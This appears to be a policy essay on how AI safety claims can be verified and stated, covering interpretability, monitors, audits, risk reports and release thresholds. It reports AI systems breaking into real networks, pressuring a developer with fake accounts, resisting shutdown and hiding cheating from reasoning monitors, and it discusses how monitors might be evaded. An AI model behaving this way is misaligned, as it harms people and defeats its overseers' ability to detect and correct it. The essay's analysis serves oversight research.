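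The model's activations might have provided a check on those transcripts, but METR could not query the main model, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. Henry argues that the model seemed uninterpretable because nobody had examined its activations. That is partly fair, but it is unclear how much examining them would have shown. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had warned seven months earlier that most existing techniques struggle with long chains of thought and agents in complex environments.

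Anthropic's interpretability team took part in two investigations of Claude models. One concerned a hacking exercise at AISI, in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

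XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement about why newer models behaved better. One explanation is improved training, and the other is that the models recognised the evaluation. Both predict the same good behaviour in a test, but intervening on the activations could help to distinguish them. If researchers suppressed a newer model's recognition of tests and it still behaved well, the training explanation would become more likely.

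The other investigation shows how a search can miss something even when the evidence is in plain text. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking evaluations in which Claude might have reached the internet, and disclosed three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known cases again and no others as serious.

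Finding all four known cases is a small test of the search's detection rate. Even if they were a random sample of such incidents, four successes out of four would show only that the rate is at least about 47%, at 95% confidence. These cases were also probably easier to find than average, because the people who designed the search already knew about them.

### Decisions that don't need a proof

Partial evidence can still justify many decisions. For example, a single confirmed mechanism for sabotage is enough to stop a release, even if the auditors cannot estimate how much of the model they have understood.

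A monitor on a deployed model can also trigger a halt, but false alarms seriously limit this use. If the model handles a billion requests a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in a million, there will be 1,000 false alarms a day, too many to withdraw the model each time. A developer can instead match the response to the strength of the evidence, by pausing one agent, sending the case to a person, or withdrawing the model if the person confirms a serious problem. AISI similarly describes monitoring as a trigger for automated safeguards or human review.

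Monitors are even more useful for deciding what people should read. Suppose 100 out of a million agent sessions involve misconduct, and reviewers have time to read 10,000. A random sample would include one of the 100 on average. If a monitor chose the 10,000 and caught 80 of the 100, reviewers would find 80 times as many for the same amount of reading. The monitor would be this useful even though its 20% miss rate is far too high for declaring the model safe.

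Mechanistic evidence can also rule out specific failures. Verifiers can already prove limited properties of small networks, so a developer could verify a small filter used alongside a frontier model even though it can't verify the model itself. The proof might show that tiny changes to a blocked input never get it past the filter, but not that the filter blocks the right inputs.

Explaining why an incident happened helps people choose the remedy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents disclosed that summer to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better network controls would address the poor security, but a model would be just as willing to do harm when it next gained access.

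An explanation can also show that a behaviour is less alarming than it looked. Nanda told Wiblin about models that had resisted shutdown in tests. A colleague read their written reasoning and found that they seemed to see shutdown as an obstacle to finishing their maths problems. When the researchers told the models that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing, the resistance disappeared. Black-box methods were enough in this case. Nanda generally advises trying the simplest technique first. A regulator could reasonably ask for white-box evidence only where simpler methods leave the question open.

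### Layers that fail together

If no single safeguard is reliable enough, the obvious response is to use several, which is the approach Nanda favours. People often compare the safeguards to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, because each has holes but a problem gets through only where the holes line up.

Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of problems. If their failures are independent, the second catches 90% of what the first misses, and together they miss 1%. If they fail on exactly the same cases, the second catches nothing that the first missed, and they still miss 10%. In general:

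P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of unsafe cases, and the second misses half of the cases that the first misses. Together they miss 5%, so adding the second halves the risk. A calculation that assumed independence would have predicted a tenfold reduction.

Nanda argues for including interpretability because it provides a "de-correlated signal", meaning its errors should differ from those of other methods. A model that writes innocent reasoning may still have revealing activations, just as a prisoner planning an escape could more easily fool someone reading their notebook than a good brain scan. A monitor can also read the early layers, before the model has had much chance to work out that it may be watched and adjust its thoughts. Nanda thinks evading such monitors is possible but very difficult, because models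 normally get little feedback about whether they have succeeded.

Training can supply that feedback. OpenAI researchers found that when they trained a model's written reasoning to look good, it still cheated on programming tasks but stopped mentioning it. Training against a white-box monitor might likewise move deception to activations the monitor doesn't detect, without removing it. If a developer trains against both monitors, the model may learn to avoid both at once, so it is worth keeping at least one monitor out of training, even though its alarms would be useful training data.

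Safeguards can fail together for more ordinary reasons. Anthropic used Claude to review transcripts of Claude, so a blind spot in the model could affect both its conduct and the review. A natural language autoencoder could have the same problem because it consists of copies of the model it describes. A safeguard can also fail because nobody has turned it on. OpenAI reported that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but the monitor was not running at the time.

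*AuditBench* provides some evidence about how much auditing tools' failures overlap. Giving the investigator transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that tests models in conversation, lowered its overall success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%. The transcripts helped it find excessive deference to users, which it caught in 41 of 64 runs with them and 17 without. But for a model that withheld information to protect animals, it succeeded in 37 runs with the transcripts and 60 without. Running the investigator both ways could therefore catch more than either approach alone. However, on the models that were hardest to audit, 9 of 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat.

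To show that two safeguards seldom fail together, researchers would have to plant problems and count the ones that both miss. By the rule of three, about 300 planted problems with no joint miss would support a joint miss rate of at most 1%. *AuditBench* has 14 behaviours, which is far too few. Until someone runs such a test, multiplying the two safeguards' miss rates gives an optimistic estimate of the risk.

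### How Anthropic's claims changed

Anthropic originally aimed for much more than partial verification. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels and required stricter safeguards at higher levels. Anthropic thought it might need interpretability at the fourth level to show "mechanistically" that a model was unlikely to behave catastrophically, which it presented as an unsolved research problem. In the policy's early thoughts on that level, Anthropic called for an "affirmative case" that its models would not try to undermine the company's safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe.

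A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. In 2024 Roger Grosse sketched three on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, one of which relied on mechanistic interpretability. Researchers would use a method such as sparse autoencoders to find "features of high concern", for example one representing an intention to carry out a harmful plan. They would then monitor these features while the model was in use. If the features became active more than a handful of times, the company would withdraw the model and return to a weaker one.

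The sketch also included a test of the method, which a commenter quotes in *Anthropic: Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*. One team would try to build a misaligned model that could misbehave in a particular context without the other team's checks detecting it. This would provide the kind of detection rate needed to interpret a clean result.

The main objection was that the features might be impossible to find. A sparse autoencoder usually learns only features that occur in its training data, and a highly concerning feature should almost never occur in normal use. Researchers could try to evoke it by instructing the model to behave badly, but a safe model should refuse to do anything catastrophic. They could also look for the feature in an earlier version of the model, or in transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model did not write, but they would have to hope that it worked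 the same way in the finished model. Having the model act out low-stakes deception, such as playing a dishonest car salesman, might help with less serious features, but researchers would still need evidence that the feature carries over from acting to real deception.

The sketch acknowledges that finding such features is an open problem. It suggests that a combination might work better, such as a feature for harmful intent being active while features for a fictional character are not. This would reduce false alarms from fiction, but it could miss a model that has harmful intentions while playing a character. The sketches warn that none of them fully addresses the risk of sabotage.

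By October 2025 the company was making a weaker claim. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of its models' own misaligned actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe was very low but not completely negligible. They focused on Claude Opus 4 and were "moderately confident" that it had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. Because neither point was sufficient on its own, they also analysed the main ways sabotage could lead to harm.

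Bowman and colleagues chose the name "risk report" because a safety case might imply that the company had reached a level of risk fixed in advance. A risk report gives the developer's best account of the risk, whatever its level. This format suits partial evidence much better, since it can include arguments that raise confidence without being conclusive. It is also a less demanding standard, because a developer can write a complete and honest report about a risk that nobody ought to accept.

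Work on the report took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and identified nine representative routes to catastrophic harm. In a talk about it, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) said that existing models could already do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. The traditional approach of arguing separately from a model's limited capabilities, its alignment and the controls around it had proved inadequate. An internal team and the outside evaluator METR reviewed the report and endorsed its risk estimate, with reservations about parts of the argument.

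In 2026 Anthropic continued to publish risk reports and added a Frontier Safety Roadmap to its policy, a public list of goals with target dates. One goal, set in February, was to build an internal system that could find ways past the company's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. Success was clearly measurable because the system could be compared with what outsiders had found. The work is useful progress, but it is behavioural testing of a specific safeguard, far from the mechanistic demonstration that the 2023 policy envisaged.

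### What outsiders can check

A developer that writes its own risk report has reasons to interpret uncertain evidence favourably. METR's review was worth more because METR saw evidence that was not in the published report. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans to go further by placing evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company. They would have access to systems, processes and data comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and would verify safety practices and report incidents.

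The terms of this access matter more for white-box methods. Someone who can only send prompts cannot check a claim about activations, and even someone with the activations may need the developer's interpretability tools or enough computing power to train their own. The Hugging Face investigation suggests that evaluators should secure the means to run the model before an incident, since METR had no way to run it afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models, data and investigator, so anyone can at least check how well an auditing tool does on those models.

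Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, doubts that access is the main obstacle. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks could mean that a model is aligned, or that training taught it to game the benchmarks.

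The objection is strong against asking auditors for an overall verdict, but weaker against asking them to check narrower claims. "The risk is very low" gives an auditor little to test, but an outsider with the right access could take a few days to check a claim such as "our monitor caught 90% of these planted behaviours and raised 12 false alarms in a million sessions". Developers who want credit for partial verification could begin by publishing claims as specific as the second.

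### The danger of false comfort

Some critics worry that people will rely too heavily on partial evidence, however carefully researchers describe it. One commenter on Nanda's post feared that companies would become overconfident that their methods catch everything and make decisions based on that confidence. A clean scan of a model's "thoughts" sounds much more conclusive than it is. A board that saw one could approve a release it would otherwise have delayed, and the scan would then be worse than having nothing.

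The risk grows when models change quickly. Wiblin suggested to Nanda that interpretability always lags somewhat, because researchers validate their tools on existing models and then apply them to a new one that may work differently. If AI speeds up its own development, new models could differ more from those used for validation, just as competition makes everyone more eager to release. Nanda replied that AI would also speed up interpretability research, and that this research needs relatively little computing power, but accepted that a misaligned AI might sabotage it. Nanda also accepted that interpretability results take judgement to assess, which would make sabotage harder to notice.

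Black-box tests can create false comfort too, and Nanda objects to holding only one kind of method to a strict standard. That objection is fair, but developers still need a rule for what a clean result allows them to do. A cautious rule would let white-box evidence block a release, but count it towards approval only if the method had a measured detection rate on realistic problems. An unreliable scan could then cause unnecessary delays, but it could not be used to justify releasing a dangerous model.

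The rule gives developers an incentive not to look inside their models if looking can only bring them bad news. They have other reasons to investigate, including avoiding incidents and understanding what they have built, but these may be weakest when a competitor is about to release a model. Outside evaluators can correct for this incentive only if they can choose which parts of a model to examine and which tests to run.

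## How to state confidence in a safety claim

A measured detection rate is useful only if it reaches the people who rely on the safety claim. Published claims are usually far shorter than the evidence behind them. "The risk is low" may fairly summarise a 186-page report, but it leaves readers to guess how low the risk is, how sure the developer is, and which models and conditions the claim covers.

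### Risk, confidence and scope

The estimated risk is the probability of a given harm, such as 1% over a year. Confidence in that estimate depends on how well the evidence supports it, and therefore on how much it might change with more evidence. Scope is the set of conditions under which the estimate applies: the model version, its uses, the time period, and the safeguards that must be working.

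The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already rates likelihood and confidence on separate scales. On the likelihood scale, "very unlikely" means a chance of at most 10%. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high", depending on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Words alone are risky in AI safety, because a 10% chance of catastrophe would count as "very unlikely" on the likelihood scale, and hardly anyone would accept it.

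Confidence matters even when two risk estimates are equal. Suppose one model has a well-established 1% risk of causing a serious accident. Another has a 90% chance of having a 0.1% risk and a 10% chance of having a 9.1% risk, which also averages 1%. If the developer had to decide without learning anything more, the two models would be equally risky. But 91% of the second model's average risk comes from the possibility that it is badly flawed, so a test that could reveal whether it is would be very valuable. Low confidence is therefore a reason to investigate before release, and a developer who reports only the 1% hides that reason from readers.

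A risk rating doesn't show how confident the assessor is, and the two can change separately. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from AI automating research and development as low. A news story carried by Webull reported that the company was less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning they no longer registered increases in ability.

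Developers are tempted to make safety claims broad in scope because new models appear so often. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic meant its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to also apply to future models, within certain limits. This saves work, but it makes those limits part of the safety claim, because nobody had tested the future models.

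Safeguards are the easiest part of a safety claim's scope to take for granted. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in filtering from May 2025 to April 2026. A statement that the risk was low "with our safeguards in place" could have been true throughout that period without applying to any of those chats.

### What a clean audit adds

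The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that 10% of models like the one under review are dangerously misaligned. An audit catches 60% of the dangerous ones, and it also raises a false alarm on 10% of the safe ones. (The 60% is close to the 58% success rate of one of the best tools in *AuditBench*, the experiment with planted secrets.)

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The audit flags 60 of the dangerous models and 90 of the safe ones. Of the 850 models that pass, 40 are dangerous, so a clean audit roughly halves the risk, from 10% to 4.7%. A flag raises it to 40%, since 60 of the 150 flagged models are dangerous.

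A second team then audits the models that passed. If its errors are independent of the first team's, it passes 16 of the 40 dangerous models and 729 of the 810 safe ones, and the risk falls to 16/745, or 2.1%. If it instead uses the same tools and always reaches the same verdict as the first team, it passes all 850 models again, and the risk stays at 4.7%. A hundred audits of this kind would sound more reassuring, but they would also leave the risk at 4.7%.

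The remaining risk depends heavily on two numbers that safety statements often omit: the risk before the audit and the detection rate. With false alarms held at 10%, a single clean audit gives these results:

| Risk before the audit | Audit catches 20% | Audit catches 60% | Audit catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 9.0% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 47% | 31% | 5.3% |

People disagree widely about the risk before an audit, and the auditor can't settle that, but they can still agree on how much the result should shift the odds. If a dangerous model passes 40% of the time and a safe one passes 90% of the time, a clean result multiplies the odds of danger by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, whatever the odds were before. Publishing the audit's detection and false alarm rates therefore lets optimists and pessimists each update their own estimate, whereas publishing only a verdict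 makes them rely on the auditor's prior estimate of the risk.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

So far the example has assumed that the stated rates are correct. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), considered what happens when the argument behind a risk estimate may be flawed. Their main case was the claim that a particle collider could not destroy the Earth. They pointed out that the overall probability of harm has two parts:

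P(harm) = P(argument sound) × P(harm if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(harm if flawed)

Suppose a developer argues that the risk of a catastrophe is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 10%. The total risk is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the claimed risk. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Lowering the claimed figure to one in a billion would therefore hardly change the total, while halving the chance of a flaw would roughly halve it.

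Flaws of this kind do occur, usually in the assumptions rather than the arithmetic. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The hacking evaluations in which Claude broke into real systems had a similar fault. Anthropic explains that the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. An argument that those tests were harmless because they were isolated would have been logical, but its premise would have been false.

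The same applies to formal proof. The best verifier in the 2026 competition gave one penalised answer among more than 3,000, so a positive result from it cannot by itself support a claim of one in a million.

The weakest part of this reasoning is the 10% risk it assumes if the argument is flawed. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so if it fails, we should return to the risk we would have estimated without it. For some dangers that estimate is tiny, and a possible flaw then matters little. If the formula didn't require this estimate, people could use it to block almost anything by imagining a flaw and assigning it a high risk. Frontier models have no long record on which to base the estimate, so people will choose very different figures. But the conclusion holds even if they disagree considerably. If the risk given a flaw is 0.1% instead of 10%, the total is still 11 in a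 million, which is eleven times the claimed risk.

A second argument can also reduce the total. If two arguments each have an independent 1% chance of being flawed, both are flawed in only 1 in 10,000 cases, and the total again falls to about 11 in a million. As with the second audit, this holds only if the two arguments would not fail for the same reasons.

### Weighing the evidence in a safety case

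Philosophers use confirmation measures to quantify how strongly evidence supports a claim. A common one divides the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false, then takes the logarithm. For the claim that a model is safe, a clean audit in the example has a ratio of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, which is about 1.2 bits. An audit that only repeats an earlier one adds nothing. A test that safe models pass 95% of the time and dangerous ones pass 90% of the time adds almost nothing, because its ratio is only 1.06.

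In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers sketched a safety case about scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. They tested models for stealth, the ability to get round oversight, and situational awareness, the ability to work out and use facts about their own circumstances. They argued that a model that failed these tests was almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming. In 2026, safety-case specialists assessed this evidence and found that the proxy tests only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked these abilities.

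The two judgements differ so much because a model can fail a test for several reasons. It may lack the ability, the testers may have given it poor tools or instructions, the tasks may differ from the ones a real schemer would face, or the model may have held back. If a dangerous model would often fail the tests too, failure is only weak evidence that a model is harmless.

The specialists' main framework is Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced in 2021. It requires an argument strong enough that no credible new information would overturn it, which fragile assurance lacks. Reviewers check that the evidence and reasoning support the main claim, search for "defeaters", meaning specific reasons the claim might be false, and judge whether the doubts they cannot remove are small enough to accept.

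Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried the framework on an invented company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wants a frontier coding agent to write code for its products, but the agent might scheme. The exercise raised three problems about timing. People need time to respond after they detect misconduct, the agent's abilities may grow while the safety claim is still in force, and some of its code will already be in robots that customers have bought. These problems all concern the scope of the claim, and testing the model alone would not reveal them.

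Barrett and colleagues also worry that a safety case can now look coherent without anyone understanding it, because developers are in a hurry and AI can write the documents. They want whoever approves a deployment to show that they can explain the case, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it, and to list what they do not understand. They have devised tests for this but have not yet tried them on anyone. They also look for simplifications that are false but "true enough" for the decision. The assumption that two audits are independent is a good candidate because it is almost never exactly true, and someone ought to check whether it is close enough.

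### Whether to put numbers on confidence

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, propose going further and calculating confidence through the whole argument. They use subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r pieces of evidence for the claim, s against it, and a constant W that is usually 2:

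belief = r/(r + s + W), disbelief = s/(r + s + W), uncertainty = W/(r + s + W)

Three results for a claim and one against give 50% belief, 17% disbelief and 33% uncertainty. With 199 for and 99 against, the figures are 66%, 33% and under 1%. If one starts with no preference either way, the best single estimate of the probability that the claim is true is 67% in both cases. The method reports uncertainty separately from this estimate, so readers can see how much confidence to place in it, which they could not tell from 67% alone.

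It also treats independent and overlapping evidence differently. If two independent teams each have three results for and one against, the method adds their evidence together, and uncertainty falls from 33% to 20%. If the teams relied on the same information, it averages their opinions, and uncertainty stays at 33%. Each step of the argument also needs an opinion. If engineers are 99% sure that a model passed its tests but only 70% sure that passing means it is safe, their confidence in the conclusion should be about 70%. They can state an assumption, such as "the monitor is running", as a condition of the conclusion, or include their doubt about it in the final figure.

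Sceptics doubt that the final figure means much. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed earlier techniques for calculating confidence and showed that these could give implausible results. They complained that proponents usually offered one worked example with a sensible answer instead of testing whether the technique led to better decisions. The same complaint applies to Herd and colleagues, who rely on a simple worked example. The figure also depends on the choice of W. With eight favourable results and none against, uncertainty is 20% if W is 2 and 56% if W is 10, and nothing about the AI system determines which value is right.

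The sceptics have the stronger argument about the overall verdict on a frontier model, where most of the inputs would be guesses. Their objection is much weaker for numbers that somebody has counted, such as how many planted problems an audit found. Calculating the other numbers can still help show which guess matters most. A developer who does this should publish the inputs so that others can replace the ones they disagree with.

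### Anthropic's rating and METR's review

Anthropic's assessment of the risk from misaligned actions by its models rose during 2026. In February, its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 called the risk "very low but not negligible", almost the same wording as in its 2025 pilot report. In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The August Risk Report raised the rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited its recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason.

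Anthropic added that the existing evidence could still plausibly support "very low". A one-word rating cannot express that uncertainty, but a range can, for instance "between 0.1% and 2% over the next year, most likely 0.5%" (invented figures). Readers could then see from the next rating whether the estimate had moved, the range had narrowed, or both.

The assessment's scope is clearer than its rating. It covers the situation as of 15 July 2026, mainly for Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. It describes eight ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe, such as planting backdoors in code or corrupting the training data of later models. Anthropic treats the claim that these eight are enough as part of the argument and defends it separately.

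The argument's first claim is that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning that they probably could not undermine the company's oversight without leaving evidence. The company's experience with earlier models, its alignment tests and its monitoring are reassuring because they found little sign of trouble, but that is weaker evidence if a model can hide what it does. The chance that this claim is false should therefore be the main concern, as the chance of a flawed argument is for Ord. Among the limitations, Anthropic lists the possibility that the models' covert capabilities are stronger than it believes.

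The wording of the other claims shows that the argument is weakest for unknown misalignment across all of a model's behaviour. Anthropic calls catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" when the company knows about the misalignment or it appears only in particular contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated when the misalignment is unknown and affects all behaviour. In that worst case, Anthropic relies mostly on the misalignment being absent, and less on catching it. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may find mistakes but can hardly count as independent.

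In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomes how much the company voluntarily disclosed, including some alarming information. Outsiders can see which of Anthropic's claims are weak only because the company grades them separately.

METR examined the misalignment section in October. According to a heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR questioned Anthropic's methodology but affirmed its conclusion that the risk is low.

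How much an external review adds depends on what the reviewers could see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" and base it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and METR did not change any of its conclusions during the publication process. The review is therefore an independent check on Anthropic's reasoning, but much less of a check on the facts, which Anthropic supplied.

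METR had reached a similar position in March. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR's main disagreement was about whether the alignment tests were sensitive enough, given how often models recognise tests. METR agreed with the overall conclusion partly because people had already used the model for weeks without a serious incident. That record is sound evidence against frequent problems, but by the rule of three it is only weak evidence against very rare ones, and it is not available on the day a model is released.

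In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support the February claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. The case for that claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

METR had far more access for the August version, including a private copy of the report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold concerns how much AI speeds up research, while the risk also depends on what people do with the faster research. A developer that reported only the risk would therefore omit that its models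 may have crossed the threshold.

Greater access also gave METR evidence that it could not publish. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it lists the kinds of evidence that it could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence could be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. The public can therefore read METR's conclusions but has to trust METR on how well the evidence supports them.

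### How hard the auditors looked

Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a common scale for this in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), with AI Assurance Levels from 1 to 4. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time with limited access, much as outside evaluators often do now. At level 4, auditors verify a company's claims continuously and with methods that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive them, which might be good enough for an international treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

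A scale like this would have made the difference between METR's October and November reviews obvious. The October review belongs near the bottom because it relied on a single document from the company. METR had much deeper access for the November review, but that was still far from continuous checking on the assumption that the company may be lying.

The levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves. A high level does not imply a low risk, because auditors working at level 4 could establish beyond doubt that a model is dangerous. Auditors with complete access but weak tools may still miss most hidden misalignment, as the investigator in *AuditBench* did with the models that were hardest to audit. A useful audit report would therefore give a detection rate as well as a level, and would state the terms of access and any right the developer had to redact or veto.

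### A template for an honest claim

"Extensive testing shows that our coding agent is safe" is a typical vague claim. Nobody could show that it is false, because it doesn't specify what the agent is supposed not to do, where, or how anyone would have noticed if it did. An honest version would fill in six entries, shown below with invented details.

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Property | The agent does not knowingly put security flaws into code. |
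| Scope | Version 3.1, on internal projects, from January to March, with a monitor running and a person reviewing every change. |
| Evidence | Investigators found no confirmed case in 30,000 sessions sampled from real work. |
| Detection rate | The monitor caught 240 of 300 planted flaws and wrongly flagged 2 in every 1,000 clean sessions. |
| Untested assumptions | Real sabotage would be as easy to spot as the planted flaws. The agent does not behave better when it suspects that someone is watching. |
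| Grounds for withdrawal | One confirmed case, a day without the monitor, a new version or tool, or a detection rate below 70% in a monthly retest. |

By the rule of three, 30,000 clean sessions would support a limit of one in 10,000 if the monitor caught everything. It catches about 80%, so the limit rises to one in 8,000. The developer could then write:

"From January to March, version 3.1 of our coding agent knowingly adds a security flaw in at most one in 8,000 internal sessions. We are 95% confident of this, assuming that real sabotage is as easy to detect as the flaws we planted and that the agent does not behave better when it suspects it is being watched. We have not tested either assumption. We will withdraw the claim if we confirm a single case, if the monitor is off for a day, if its detection rate falls below 70%, or if we change the model or its tools."

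The 95% figure accounts only for bad luck in the sample, not for the chance that an assumption is false. That chance may well be the larger source of doubt, so the developer should state separately how much it trusts each assumption. An auditor could check most of the other entries by planting new flaws, reading the monitor's logs and confirming which version is running.

Someone still has to decide whether the claim is good enough. If the agent handles 80,000 sessions between January and March, the limit allows ten in which it knowingly adds a flaw. The decision depends on how many of those ten the human reviewers would catch.

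## What society should assume without full verification

A regulator who has a careful safety claim must still decide what the developer may do, usually before anyone has verified the model. The evidence will often be inconclusive, so a lot depends on what happens by default when nobody can prove the model safe or unsafe.

### Unverified does not mean unsafe

An unverified model may still be safe, because "unverified" describes only the evidence about it. Nobody has mechanistically verified any frontier model in use in December 2026, yet most use of these models ends without serious harm. Treating every unverified model as unsafe would mean banning all of them, including any that are safe. But if society assumed models were safe until someone proved otherwise, it would reward developers for not looking for problems.

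The burden of proof determines the outcome when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a developer cannot show that a new model is safe, and the government cannot show that it is dangerous. The model stays unreleased if the burden is on the developer, but the release goes ahead if it is on the government. Other fields place the burden according to which mistake is worse. Criminal courts put it on the prosecution because punishing an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. Drug regulators put it on the manufacturer because patients cannot test a medicine for themselves.

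The stage of development also limits what a regulator can reasonably ask for. Before training there is no model to test, so the developer can offer only a forecast of the model's abilities, a plan for protecting the weights, and a list of results that would make it stop. Before internal use the developer can provide test results, and before release it can add a record of the internal use.

Rules that apply only at release miss much of the danger. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be working on a benchmark, not serving customers. In September 2026, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote to the US Senate about such incidents. The letter (ARI, 2026) calls for mandatory, independent examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". Companies' own rules can have the same gap. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan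 Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who complains that a compliance framework Anthropic wrote to supplement its main safety policy has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

### A threshold for going ahead

A simple way to choose the default is to compare the expected loss with the benefit. Go ahead if

p × L < B

where p is the chance that going ahead causes a catastrophe, L is the loss if it does, and B is the benefit. Dividing both sides by L gives a threshold: p has to be below B/L. The table applies this to a model whose estimated chance of causing a catastrophe is between 0.5% and 5%.

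| Loss compared with benefit | Highest acceptable chance | Estimate of 0.5% to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10% | Passes |
| 50 times | 2% | Could pass or fail |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | Fails |

(A stricter version counts the benefit only if no catastrophe happens. The threshold is then B/(B + L), which lowers 10% to 9.1% and barely changes the other two.)

Two experts whose estimates differ by a factor of ten would still make the same decision in the top and bottom rows. Their disagreement affects the decision only if the loss is between 20 and 200 times the benefit. Outside that range, it would be more useful to debate how bad the worst outcome could be.

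The worst outcome depends partly on whether anyone can stop the model once it starts causing harm. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). If a working switch reduced the possible loss from 1,000 times the benefit to 10 times, the acceptable chance of that loss would rise from 0.1% to 10%. But a switch helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, and it can't stop other people from running their own copies of a model whose weights have been published. The same estimate of risk could therefore justify offering a model through a company's own servers but not publishing its weights.

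### What the threshold leaves out

The rule compares going ahead with never going ahead, although the real alternative is usually to wait. Suppose the loss from a catastrophe would be 50 times the benefit of release, and the chance of catastrophe is 1.5%. The rule permits release because 1.5% is below the 2% threshold. But if the benefits would build up evenly over the next 20 years, waiting one year gives up only about 5% of them. Waiting is then better if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points, which one decent audit might do.

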